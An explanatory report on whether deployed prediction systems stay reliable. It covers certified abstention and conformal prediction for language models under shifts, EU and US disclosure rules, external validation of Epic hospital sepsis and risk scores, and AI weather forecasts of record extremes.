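|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
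| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

Priye and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-14B, an open model that chose which software tool to call in response to a single request. It chose correctly 83% of the time. The next table shows the share of requests that the certified gate answered, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

| Required accuracy | One certificate for all tools | Separate certificates for four categories of tool |
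|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 84% |
| 80% | 79% | 41% |
| 90% | 17% | 9% |

A more accurate model could answer more requests at the same standard. But these figures cover single tool calls, and an agent that makes dozens of calls in a row could go wrong even if each call met the 90% standard.

A developer can merge groups to get more cases for each certificate, but the merged groups may mean little to the user. Priye and colleagues tested this on requests to a digital assistant, which fall into 18 scenarios. When they allowed merging only within a scenario, the share of requests with a certified answer fell by 17 to 25 percentage points. On average, fewer than six of the 18 scenarios had any certified answers.

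### When the requests change

In a separate experiment, Priye and colleagues used small language models trained to sort customers' requests into 150 types, with a gate meant to be right at least 90% of the time. They changed the requests after certification. Some requests were out of scope, meaning they fitted none of the types.

An increase in out-of-scope requests can make a gate's answers less accurate overall, even if it treats each kind of request as before. Suppose a gate answers 80% of in-scope requests, with 95% of those answers correct, and 40% of out-of-scope requests, all incorrectly. If 5% of 1,000 requests are out of scope, the gate gives 780 answers, of which 722 (93%) are correct. If 30% are out of scope, it gives 680 answers, of which 532 (78%) are correct.

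The experiment included this kind of change and a form of concept shift, in which the researchers turned some of the models' confident correct answers into errors. In the table, precision is the share of answers that were correct.

| Change | Response | Precision | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Keep the old gate | 0.753 | Not given |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight using the true proportions | 0.935 | 0.455 |
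| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight using estimated proportions | 0.867 | 0.687 |
| Concept shift, 5% severity | Recertify with newly labelled requests | 0.913 | 0.517 |
| Concept shift, 10% severity | Recertify with newly labelled requests | No answers | 0 |

Exact reweighting restored the required precision, but the gate then answered fewer than half of the requests. A real user would have to estimate the new proportions, and reweighting with estimated proportions missed the 90% target. Neither reweighting nor universal adaptability can correct the concept shift, so the researchers recertified the gate with new labels.

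Monitoring was also too slow to prevent harm from small changes. The monitor checked the true answers for 5% of requests, and within 2,000 probes it detected a concept shift of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time. Such a small shift is hard to detect because a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7.5% adds only two or three mistakes among 100 checked answers.

### Certified abstention under unfamiliar shifts

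*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested certified abstention on two larger models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B (0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters). Each model chose from a list of options and gave each option a probability. The researchers fine-tuned the models on four familiar tasks and set the thresholds using calibration data from those tasks, in some cases adding data from two other tasks. They then tested the models on nine shifted datasets, including banking requests with 77 possible answers, exam questions, news with an unusual mix of topics, and familiar questions with reworded options.

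To set a threshold, the procedure starts with the strictest candidate and tests progressively looser ones on held-out data. It stops when the data no longer support 90% confidence that the error rate among answered cases is below the target. This gives a guarantee for new cases from the calibrated population. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they counted failures under those shifts instead. They trained each model three times, giving 27 tests per model. The table shows the results for a target error rate of 10%.

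| Rule for answering | Qwen3-0.6B: answered | Average error | Tests above 10% | Qwen3-4B: answered | Average error | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability above a certified threshold | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Conformal set contains one option | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 |
| Learned uncertainty score, certified threshold | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
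| Full SHIFT-JEV method | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 |

If the 90% guarantee had carried over to the new datasets, we would expect at most about three failures in 27 tests, apart from chance variation in the test data. The learned scores came fairly close. They use the number of options and the gap between the two most likely ones, which probably explains why they transferred better than a threshold on the highest probability. The conformal rule did badly on error rates, but its coverage guarantee is marginal, so it doesn't apply separately to cases where the set has one member.

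The full method also measures how far each input is from the calibration data and applies a stricter threshold to unfamiliar inputs, but this made little difference. Applying the stricter threshold to every input gave the fewest failures, three for the smaller model and two for the larger one. Saeed and colleagues found this rule only after seeing the results, however, and say it needs confirmation.

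A dataset on which the model answers nothing counts as having no errors, which lowers the average error. With a target of 5%, the full method had no failures, but only because it answered none of the shifted questions with the smaller model and 1.4% of them with the larger one. There was too little calibration data to certify answering more. It takes 45 answers without a mistake to be 90% confident that the error rate is below 5%, and considerably more answers with a realistic number of mistakes.

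Abstention worked poorly when none of the options was right. Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from some familiar questions, and the full method abstained on only about 40% of these questions with either model. With the larger model, the share was 72%, 14% or 38% depending on the training run, so a single run could have been very misleading.

They also simulated streams of requests that changed partway through. Monitors based on confidence or on how unusual the inputs looked did not detect a change in the mix of correct answers. When all of the later requests came from the new mix, a simple test of how often the model chose each answer detected the change in 95% of streams for the smaller model and 99% for the larger one, and it needed about 36 requests. The test doesn't require correct answers because it compares only the model's own choices. The small concept shift in Priye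 and colleagues' experiment was much harder to detect because it showed up mainly in whether the answers were right.

Switching the method to its stricter threshold after an alarm doesn't necessarily make the remaining answers safe. On exam questions, the switch reduced the share of streams with an error rate above 10% from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On customer requests that often fitted none of the options, the share for the smaller model rose from 20% to 38%.

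Retraining the model on the new tasks requires a new certificate, which can also be unreliable if the calibration set is small. After retraining, Saeed and colleagues recertified each task with 160 cases. On financial news, the smaller model then answered only five of 400 test questions (1.2%) and got two of them wrong (40%). The larger model did much better on the customer requests, answering 67% of them with an error rate of 3.5%.

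### When the model's settings change

A provider can also change a model's outputs without retraining it. Many providers quantise a model, storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. They may also change its temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even when raised and concentrates them on the most likely options when lowered.

Suppose a model gives four possible answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the conformal cut-off keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.10. The prediction set contains the first three. If each answer is a single token, halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01. The ranking stays the same, but the set now contains only the first two answers, so it misses the correct answer if that is the third.

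Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured this effect on eight small models, with at most about 7 billion parameters. They combined three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures to get 12 configurations, and distinguished three promises that a conformal method could make:

- **Validity for one configuration** means that coverage reaches the target, here 90%, under a setting known in advance. The user calibrates under that setting.
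- **Validity for a mixture** means that coverage reaches the target on average over a stable mix of settings. The user pools calibration data from the same mix.
- **Validity for every configuration** means that coverage reaches the target under each setting separately. The user calculates a cut-off for each setting and always applies the one that gives the largest sets.

The table shows the eight models' average results on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions with up to ten options. In every row, the models ran at the lowest precision and temperature.

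| Calibration | Coverage | Options in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Under the setting in use | 90% | 7.1 |
| Under one of the other 11 settings, on average | 64% | 4.0 |
| Pooled over all 12 settings | 69% | 4.4 |
| Cut-off that gives the largest sets | 92% | 7.5 |

With the worst choice of calibration setting, average coverage fell to 51%. The pooled method's 69% coverage is consistent with its theorem because all of the test questions came from one setting instead of the mixture. But a guarantee that holds on average over the mixture would give little protection to a user whose questions always come from that setting.

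Calibrating for one configuration gives the smallest sets that reach the target, but the user has to know the setting and recalibrate whenever it changes. Protecting all 12 configurations requires calibration data from each, covers only those 12, and makes the sets larger than necessary under most settings. The increase in size in the table is small because low temperatures usually need the loosest cut-off anyway. In the four-answer example, lowering the cut-off to 0.05 would keep the third answer after the temperature is halved, but it would also let in the fourth answer at the original temperature.

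Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried to infer which settings were plausible from the model's outputs and seek coverage only in those. This method had an average coverage of 97%, but its sets contained 8.6 options on average, so they excluded very few. Its theorem guarantees coverage only on average over settings.

A mismatch doesn't always lower coverage. When the models sorted encyclopedia entries into topics, average coverage under the wrong settings was 80% for Qwen2.5-3B but 95% for the larger Qwen2.5-7B. The user therefore can't correct for a mismatch by assuming it always has the same effect. The study covers only tasks with a fixed list of answers, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for free text.

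### What EU law requires model makers to disclose

Users can recalibrate after a change only if they know about it. In the European Union, the AI Act sets out what makers of general-purpose models must tell downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on those models. A firm that builds a message-sorting system on someone else's model is a downstream provider, but a hospital that buys the finished system is not. This duty therefore doesn't require model makers to inform most downstream users directly.

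The rule has applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Article 53* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to investigate model makers, order corrections and impose fines.

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires model makers to give downstream providers up-to-date documentation that enables "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters, relevant software versions, and the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs. The maker must also describe the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, where applicable.

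This list doesn't include test results, accuracy figures, error bounds, quantisation or temperature. A downstream provider could argue that it can't understand a model's limitations without some of this information, but the Act doesn't name any particular measure. Makers must also document how they tested the model and what the evaluations found, but they only have to give those results to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request. Article 53 doesn't set a minimum accuracy or require a statistical guarantee. Makers of open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties if they publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information, unless the model is classed as posing systemic risk.

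The AI Office sent model makers its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mondaq reports that some of the requests covered independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The answers go to the regulator, so they don't necessarily help a company decide whether to build on a model. A downstream provider that suspects a maker of breaking the rules can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2) (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

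The Act has separate requirements for high-risk AI systems. According to Mukundan and colleagues, these cover testing, accuracy, robustness and information for the organisations that use the systems. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that recent amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until then, a company that wants test results or advance notice of a change in settings may have to negotiate for them in its contract with the model's maker.

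## Hospital risk scores checked after deployment

A hospital risk score is easier to check than a chatbot because the patient's record later shows what happened. The largest group of such checks covers models from Epic Systems, an American company that had 41.3% of the inpatient market for electronic health records in 2025. Epic trains predictive models on data from a few hospitals and offers the models to its customers. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert and how staff should respond, so Epic can't know in advance which decisions its predictions will inform.

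### Epic's figures and outside tests

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined 22 studies that tested Epic's tools on more than 2.3 million patients. They compared the tools by AUROC, the probability that a tool ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

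| Tool | Studies | Pooled AUROC | Lowest and highest results | Epic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Deterioration index | 7 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care | 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Death in intensive care | 1 | 0.89 | – | 0.90 |

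The deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, nearly matched Epic's figure, but the first sepsis model fell far short. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model to help staff treat it early.

The model may have fallen short because it used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards adds little. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers counted only scores from before treatment began.

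An accurate average can still mislead a buyer, because a tool's performance can vary between hospitals. The deterioration index's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Patel and colleagues conclude that the pooled figures don't describe how a tool will perform at any particular site.

The pooled figures also have weaknesses. The readmission tool's lowest result came from only 467 patients, all receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital. Publication bias may instead have made the pooled results look better, if hospitals with poor results were less likely to publish them. The pooled sepsis figure comes from only two organisations, a network of nine hospitals and the University of Michigan.

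### The second sepsis model at four health systems

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original model.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency department visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned it first. For each system, they found the cutoff score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 60%) and calculated the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who developed sepsis.

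| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

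The new model did better than the old one at every site. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new model from three sites, so this time its figures were close to the outside results, which varied more. In the same study, the old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so it too reached Epic's figure in at least one site.

Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral centres, which treat more complicated patients. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have on arrival than those that develop in hospital.

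The 60% figure also excludes some sepsis cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and they left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest meant giving a warning in only 42% of all cases.

Staff could see the alerts during the study, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders. However, sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, and all four systems had already been using alerts from the old model.

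### Why one threshold doesn't work everywhere

Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. The AUROC can't reveal this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a hospital halved every score, the patients' ranks and the AUROC wouldn't change, but a threshold of 37 would flag only the patients who had originally scored 74 or more.

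Tuning doesn't put the scores on a common scale either. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk, even though the hospitals had trained the model on their own patients. So the nurses in the earlier example, who should check anyone with a risk above 20%, can't use the plug-in response of checking everyone who scores above 20. Someone first has to find out what risk each score corresponds to at their hospital.

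Even if the scale were the same everywhere, the positive predictive value would depend on how common sepsis is. Suppose an alert catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. In a hospital where 60 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it flags 36 of them and 94 others, so 28% of alerts are correct. In a hospital where 20 of every 1,000 develop sepsis, it flags 12 of them and 98 others, so 11% of alerts are correct, even though the AUROC can be identical in both hospitals.

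This is how MetroHealth could have the highest AUROC in the study but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon. Per 1,000 encounters, MetroHealth's alert would correctly flag about 11 patients and wrongly flag 43, while Oregon's would correctly flag about 38 and wrongly flag 110. A larger share of Oregon's alerts would be correct, but its staff would also have to deal with many more false ones.

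Whether an alert is worth acting on also depends on the user's losses from errors. The nurses' loss is 4 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm. At Michigan, 13 of every 100 flagged patients have sepsis, so checking all 100 gives a total loss of 87, while ignoring the alerts gives 52. The corresponding losses are 74 and 104 at Oregon, and 80 for either choice at MetroHealth. A policy of catching 60% of cases would therefore help the nurses in Oregon and harm those in Michigan, who would need a higher threshold and have to accept more missed cases.

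Patel and colleagues found similar differences with other tools. At a threshold of 45, the end-of-life tool identified 63% of the patients with metastatic cancer who died within a year, but only 23% of those who died in a general population aged 65 and over. The researchers advise each hospital to set thresholds by net benefit, which weighs correct alerts against false ones for a particular use, instead of relying on Epic's general guidelines.

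The AUROC can also be high because many patients are easy to classify. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the model's AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up about three quarters of the sepsis cases. Two thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and few of those patients had sepsis. Ranking them below sicker patients raises the AUROC but doesn't help a doctor on a ward decide which patients to worry about.

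### Three definitions of sepsis

No single test establishes whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers have to define it from patients' records. Dutta and colleagues compared three common definitions on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in 2024. The model produced scores, but staff didn't see them. The table shows the results at thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms.

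| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The patients and scores were the same in every row. A vendor could truthfully advertise an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.85, so a buyer needs to know which definition of sepsis was used. The definition that gave the highest AUROC didn't give the most reliable alerts, partly because SEP-1 counts fewer than half as many cases as Sepsis-3.

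Under Sepsis-3, the definition used in training, the balanced threshold was 9, which caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all encounters. Even at the highest thresholds, fewer than half of the flagged patients had sepsis. The score alone would therefore never justify giving a drug that doctors should give only when the risk is above 80%.

### Counting patients or counting alerts

The Epic model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so researchers also have to decide what counts as one prediction. Most of the results above count each patient encounter once. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show how much this choice matters. They tested the second model, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston.

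The patient-level analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, the highest score of the whole stay. Suppose a patient triggers alerts on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, then another on Friday a few hours before developing sepsis. The analysis counts this as one success, although the staff saw three false alarms before the correct alert.

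Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis. The shorter stays gave patients without sepsis less time to trigger a false alarm, which makes the model look better.

The prediction-level analysis is closer to what staff experience. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, the researchers took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours.

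| Analysis | AUROC | False alerts for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Patient level | 0.86 | 6 |
| Prediction level | 0.62 | 24 |

Other researchers found a smaller drop. In prediction-level analyses, Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.84 over eight hours, and Wong and colleagues report 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours. The lack of tuning at Tufts may explain some of the difference, but the way the AUROC was calculated probably matters too. Tuttle and colleagues calculated it separately for each hour since admission and averaged the results. At Tufts, most sepsis began within 12 hours of admission, and alerts were most common in the first two. Pooling all hours can therefore raise the AUROC of a model that gives new arrivals higher scores, even though this doesn't help staff choose between patients who arrived at the same time.

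The studies' results on false alarms were closer. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours, compared with 25 at Tufts.

Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts and found that an eight-hour silence after each alert greatly reduced the total. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They explain that an early false alarm can suppress the alert that would have come shortly before sepsis began. A hospital therefore needs to test the whole alert system, including the silencing rule, not only the score.

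### Can a model ever be validated for good?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is permanently validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time.

In one study of ovarian tumours, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. Differences like this can make it hard to apply predictions from one centre at another. Researchers tested a model for deaths from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. They estimated from the results that actual deaths in a new setting could be from 0.23 to 1.89 times the number predicted.

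Multicalibration can correct for some changes in the mix of patients, but not for a model that has learned to recognise the equipment. One model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on characteristics such as age and on scan details such as the scanner model, the AUROC fell to 0.52. The model had apparently learned more about which patients get which scans than about the appearance of fractures.

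A risk score can become seriously miscalibrated over time. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. At the start of a ten-year period in Britain and Ireland, it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the growing error.

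Van Calster and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring a model after the initial local test and updating it when necessary. Even good results from dozens of recent studies would not guarantee good performance in the next hospital. In *From bedside to bench* (2026), Si, Collins and colleagues likewise say that researchers must repeat external validation as patients and care change.

Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) make the main argument for less external validation in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*. They say a new model may not need immediate external validation if its developers used a large dataset that represents the intended patients, measured the predictors and outcomes as hospitals will measure them, and did a proper internal validation.

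Data from a trial of trauma patients show that a model's performance on its own training data can be exaggerated when the sample is small. With small samples, the AUROC on the training data could be anywhere from 0.7 to nearly 1, although a model trained on the full dataset had an AUROC of 0.815. With very large samples, the exaggeration almost disappeared. With that much data, setting patients aside for a test reveals little, and developers may do better to train on everyone.

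Developers can check whether a model's performance differs between regions by leaving out one region at a time during training and testing the model on it. The makers of a COVID-19 model did this with 74,944 patients in nine regions of the UK. The AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region.

This reply is compatible with the case for local validation, since Collins and colleagues still recommend periodic checks and say that most models need testing on new data. Ben Van Calster co-wrote both papers. Both criticise journals that demand an external validation in every paper about a new model, because researchers may respond by reporting whichever convenient dataset gives a good result.

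The conditions are hard to meet for a model that a company trains at a few hospitals and sells to hundreds. Mass General Brigham came much closer to meeting them by training Epic's second model on about 250,000 of its own encounters from 2023. The model's AUROC on its 2024 patients was 0.89, slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic had reported. A hospital system that trains the model on its own patients has less reason to worry that it will rank them badly. Mass General Brigham still needed the 2024 test, or a similar one, to choose a threshold and estimate how many false alarms to expect.

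### What a local check costs

The main obstacle to checking a risk score is often getting enough cases. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes drawn from a large dataset. Their results support the rule of thumb that validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases. With 100 cases, an estimated sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

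At MetroHealth, 1.8% of encounters involved sepsis, so collecting 100 cases takes about 5,600 encounters, or a few weeks. Small hospitals need much longer. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals, the smallest type in the study, had 11,215 encounters between them in five and a half months. These included 102 cases of sepsis under Sepsis-3 but only 19 under SEP-1. At that rate, collecting 100 SEP-1 cases would take about 29 months. By then, the way the hospitals treat patients might have changed since the test began.

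Tuning can take even more data than testing. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends tuning the second sepsis model on at least 35,000 encounters, and that the same two hospitals would need about 17 months to accumulate that many.

Small hospitals could join a larger study without sharing patient records. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied each analysed their own data and shared only the results. But a small hospital couldn't work out which threshold to use from a pooled result, as the range from 14 to 37 shows.

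Validation also takes staff time. At Mass General Brigham, staff matched the model's inputs to the hospital system's records, wrote database queries to identify sepsis under each definition, and reviewed 35 patient records to check the queries. Riley and colleagues note that collecting new data for a validation can be slow and expensive, while existing records are cheaper but may lack important measurements. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a tool silently before using it and to budget for continued monitoring.

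A silent test delays any benefit from the tool, and it isn't always practical. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both sepsis models silently, but the hospitals were already relying on the alerts.

A hospital can reduce the work of checking risk scores by concentrating on those that affect its decisions. Riley and colleagues tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. Its predictions were accurate up to about 15% but too high above 20%. Those errors would probably matter little to a doctor who changes treatment at a predicted risk of 5%, but a doctor who changes it at 30% would treat some patients unnecessarily.

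One year of data may be too little to detect drift in rare outcomes. Suppose EuroSCORE predicts an average death risk of 5.6% for heart operations, and the true rate is 4.1%. A hospital that performs 1,000 operations a year would expect 56 deaths and have about 41, a gap of roughly twice the typical random variation. A hospital that performs 250 would expect 14 deaths and have about 10, which could easily be chance. The smaller hospital might need four years of data to detect an error that the larger one could detect in one year.

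### What US rules require

US rules have recently required software vendors to tell hospitals more about predictive tools, but most of those requirements are about to end. The rules come from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for health-record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments.

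Developers have to provide detailed information about predictive tools they supply as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. These disclosures, often called model cards, give hospitals some insight into how a tool was designed and tested. The requirements began on 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

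ONC published a rule on 28 October 2026 that removes the disclosure requirements, effective 28 December. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the rule also removes the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Developers no longer have to submit plans for testing their certified software in real use, and must report test results only for certain interfaces that exchange data with other programs.

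ONC argued in its proposal that the model cards lacked demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Developers told ONC that most clinical users didn't engage with the cards. That is weak evidence that the cards were useless, because the people who most need them are the staff who choose, test and monitor a model, not the doctor responding to an alert. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements, TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports. After the public comments, ONC removed only 14 of the 34 certification criteria it had proposed to drop, but it still ended the model card requirements.

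Hospitals may now have to do more of the checking without paying less for the software. Some commenters warned ONC that healthcare providers would have to verify what products can do and negotiate for features that certification used to guarantee. In its economic analysis, ONC assumes developers will invest their savings in new technology instead of lowering prices, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

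ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) presented the disclosures as a way to help clinicians comply with federal rules against discrimination in the use of decision-support tools. The new rule leaves those anti-discrimination rules in place, so a hospital may have to comply with them using less information from its vendor. The certification requirements apply to developers, so even the old version didn't require a hospital to test a score on its own patients.

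Some predictive tools also count as medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Si and colleagues explain that software for supporting clinical decisions is exempt if it meets four legal criteria. They suggest that a simple calculator for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke could be exempt. A sepsis alert based on boosted trees would typically be a class II device, the middle of the FDA's three risk classes, because doctors can't see how it reaches its results. Epic's second sepsis model also uses boosted trees, but a product's classification depends on its exact purpose and what its maker claims it can do.

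## AI weather forecasts, record extremes and farmers' decisions

Weather forecasts have even more kinds of users than hospital risk scores, from farmers choosing a sowing date to officials deciding whether to evacuate a town. AI models can now produce forecasts in minutes on a single graphics processor. They often have lower average error, on standard measures, than the physical simulations that weather services run on supercomputers.

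Developers don't train AI weather models for any particular user. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) explains that a typical model takes the current state of the global atmosphere and predicts the state about six hours later. Training reduces the average error of these short forecasts over the whole globe. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own prediction as the next starting point. This procedure doesn't limit how large the errors can be in weather unlike the training data. The studies that tested the models on record-breaking weather measure those errors but don't prove a bound on them.

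### Why physical equations might extrapolate better

A physics-based model solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere. The equations are the same at 41°C as at 39°C, even in a place where the temperature has never passed 40°C. AI models usually learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physical model, and many use only the years from 1979 to about 2018. If a place never passed 40°C in those years, the training data contain no example of hotter weather there, and reweighting the data can't add one.

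An AI model may still predict a local record well, because it learns from the whole globe and the record may resemble familiar weather elsewhere. GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 well, possibly because the rainfall shared features with past extremes in other places. Physics-based models can also be wrong in unusual conditions, because they have to approximate processes that are too small to simulate.

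### The first test on record-breaking weather

The first global assessment, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), found that HRES, the high-resolution physics-based simulation of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), forecast these extremes better than the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The study divided the land into a grid and found each cell's most extreme values for each calendar month between 1979 and 2017. In 2020, the weather passed these values 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. One heatwave can account for many of these records, because each cell and time counts separately.

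Over the whole year, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. But HRES had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in forecasts made a few days ahead or less. The AI models predicted too few records, and they underestimated events more the further those events exceeded the previous record, as if the predictions had a soft limit. The researchers found the same pattern for 2018. They concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation, which they thought AI models that forecast probabilities would probably share, since those learn from the same history. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

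### A forecast of the mean can't predict a record

All three AI models give a single value for each place and time. Training them to minimise squared error makes them predict the mean of the possible outcomes, which can fall short of a record even when there is a substantial chance of one.

Suppose the old record is 40°C. On each of 100 days, the best possible forecast two days ahead is a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The temperature will pass 40°C on about 16 of those days. A perfect forecast of the mean is 38°C every time, so it predicts none of these records. It also appears less accurate as we select more extreme days.

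| Days selected | Average temperature | Shortfall of the perfect mean forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 38.0°C | 0 |
| Above 40°C | 41.1°C | 3.1°C |
| Above 41°C | 41.9°C | 3.9°C |
| Above 42°C | 42.7°C | 4.7°C |

A probability forecast based on the same knowledge correctly gives a 16% chance of a record each day. A user who prepares for heat when the risk is above 10% would prepare on all 100 days, and one who prepares only when it is above 50% would never prepare. Neither user could make this decision from the mean alone, just as the retailer in the earlier example couldn't decide how much to stock from mean demand.

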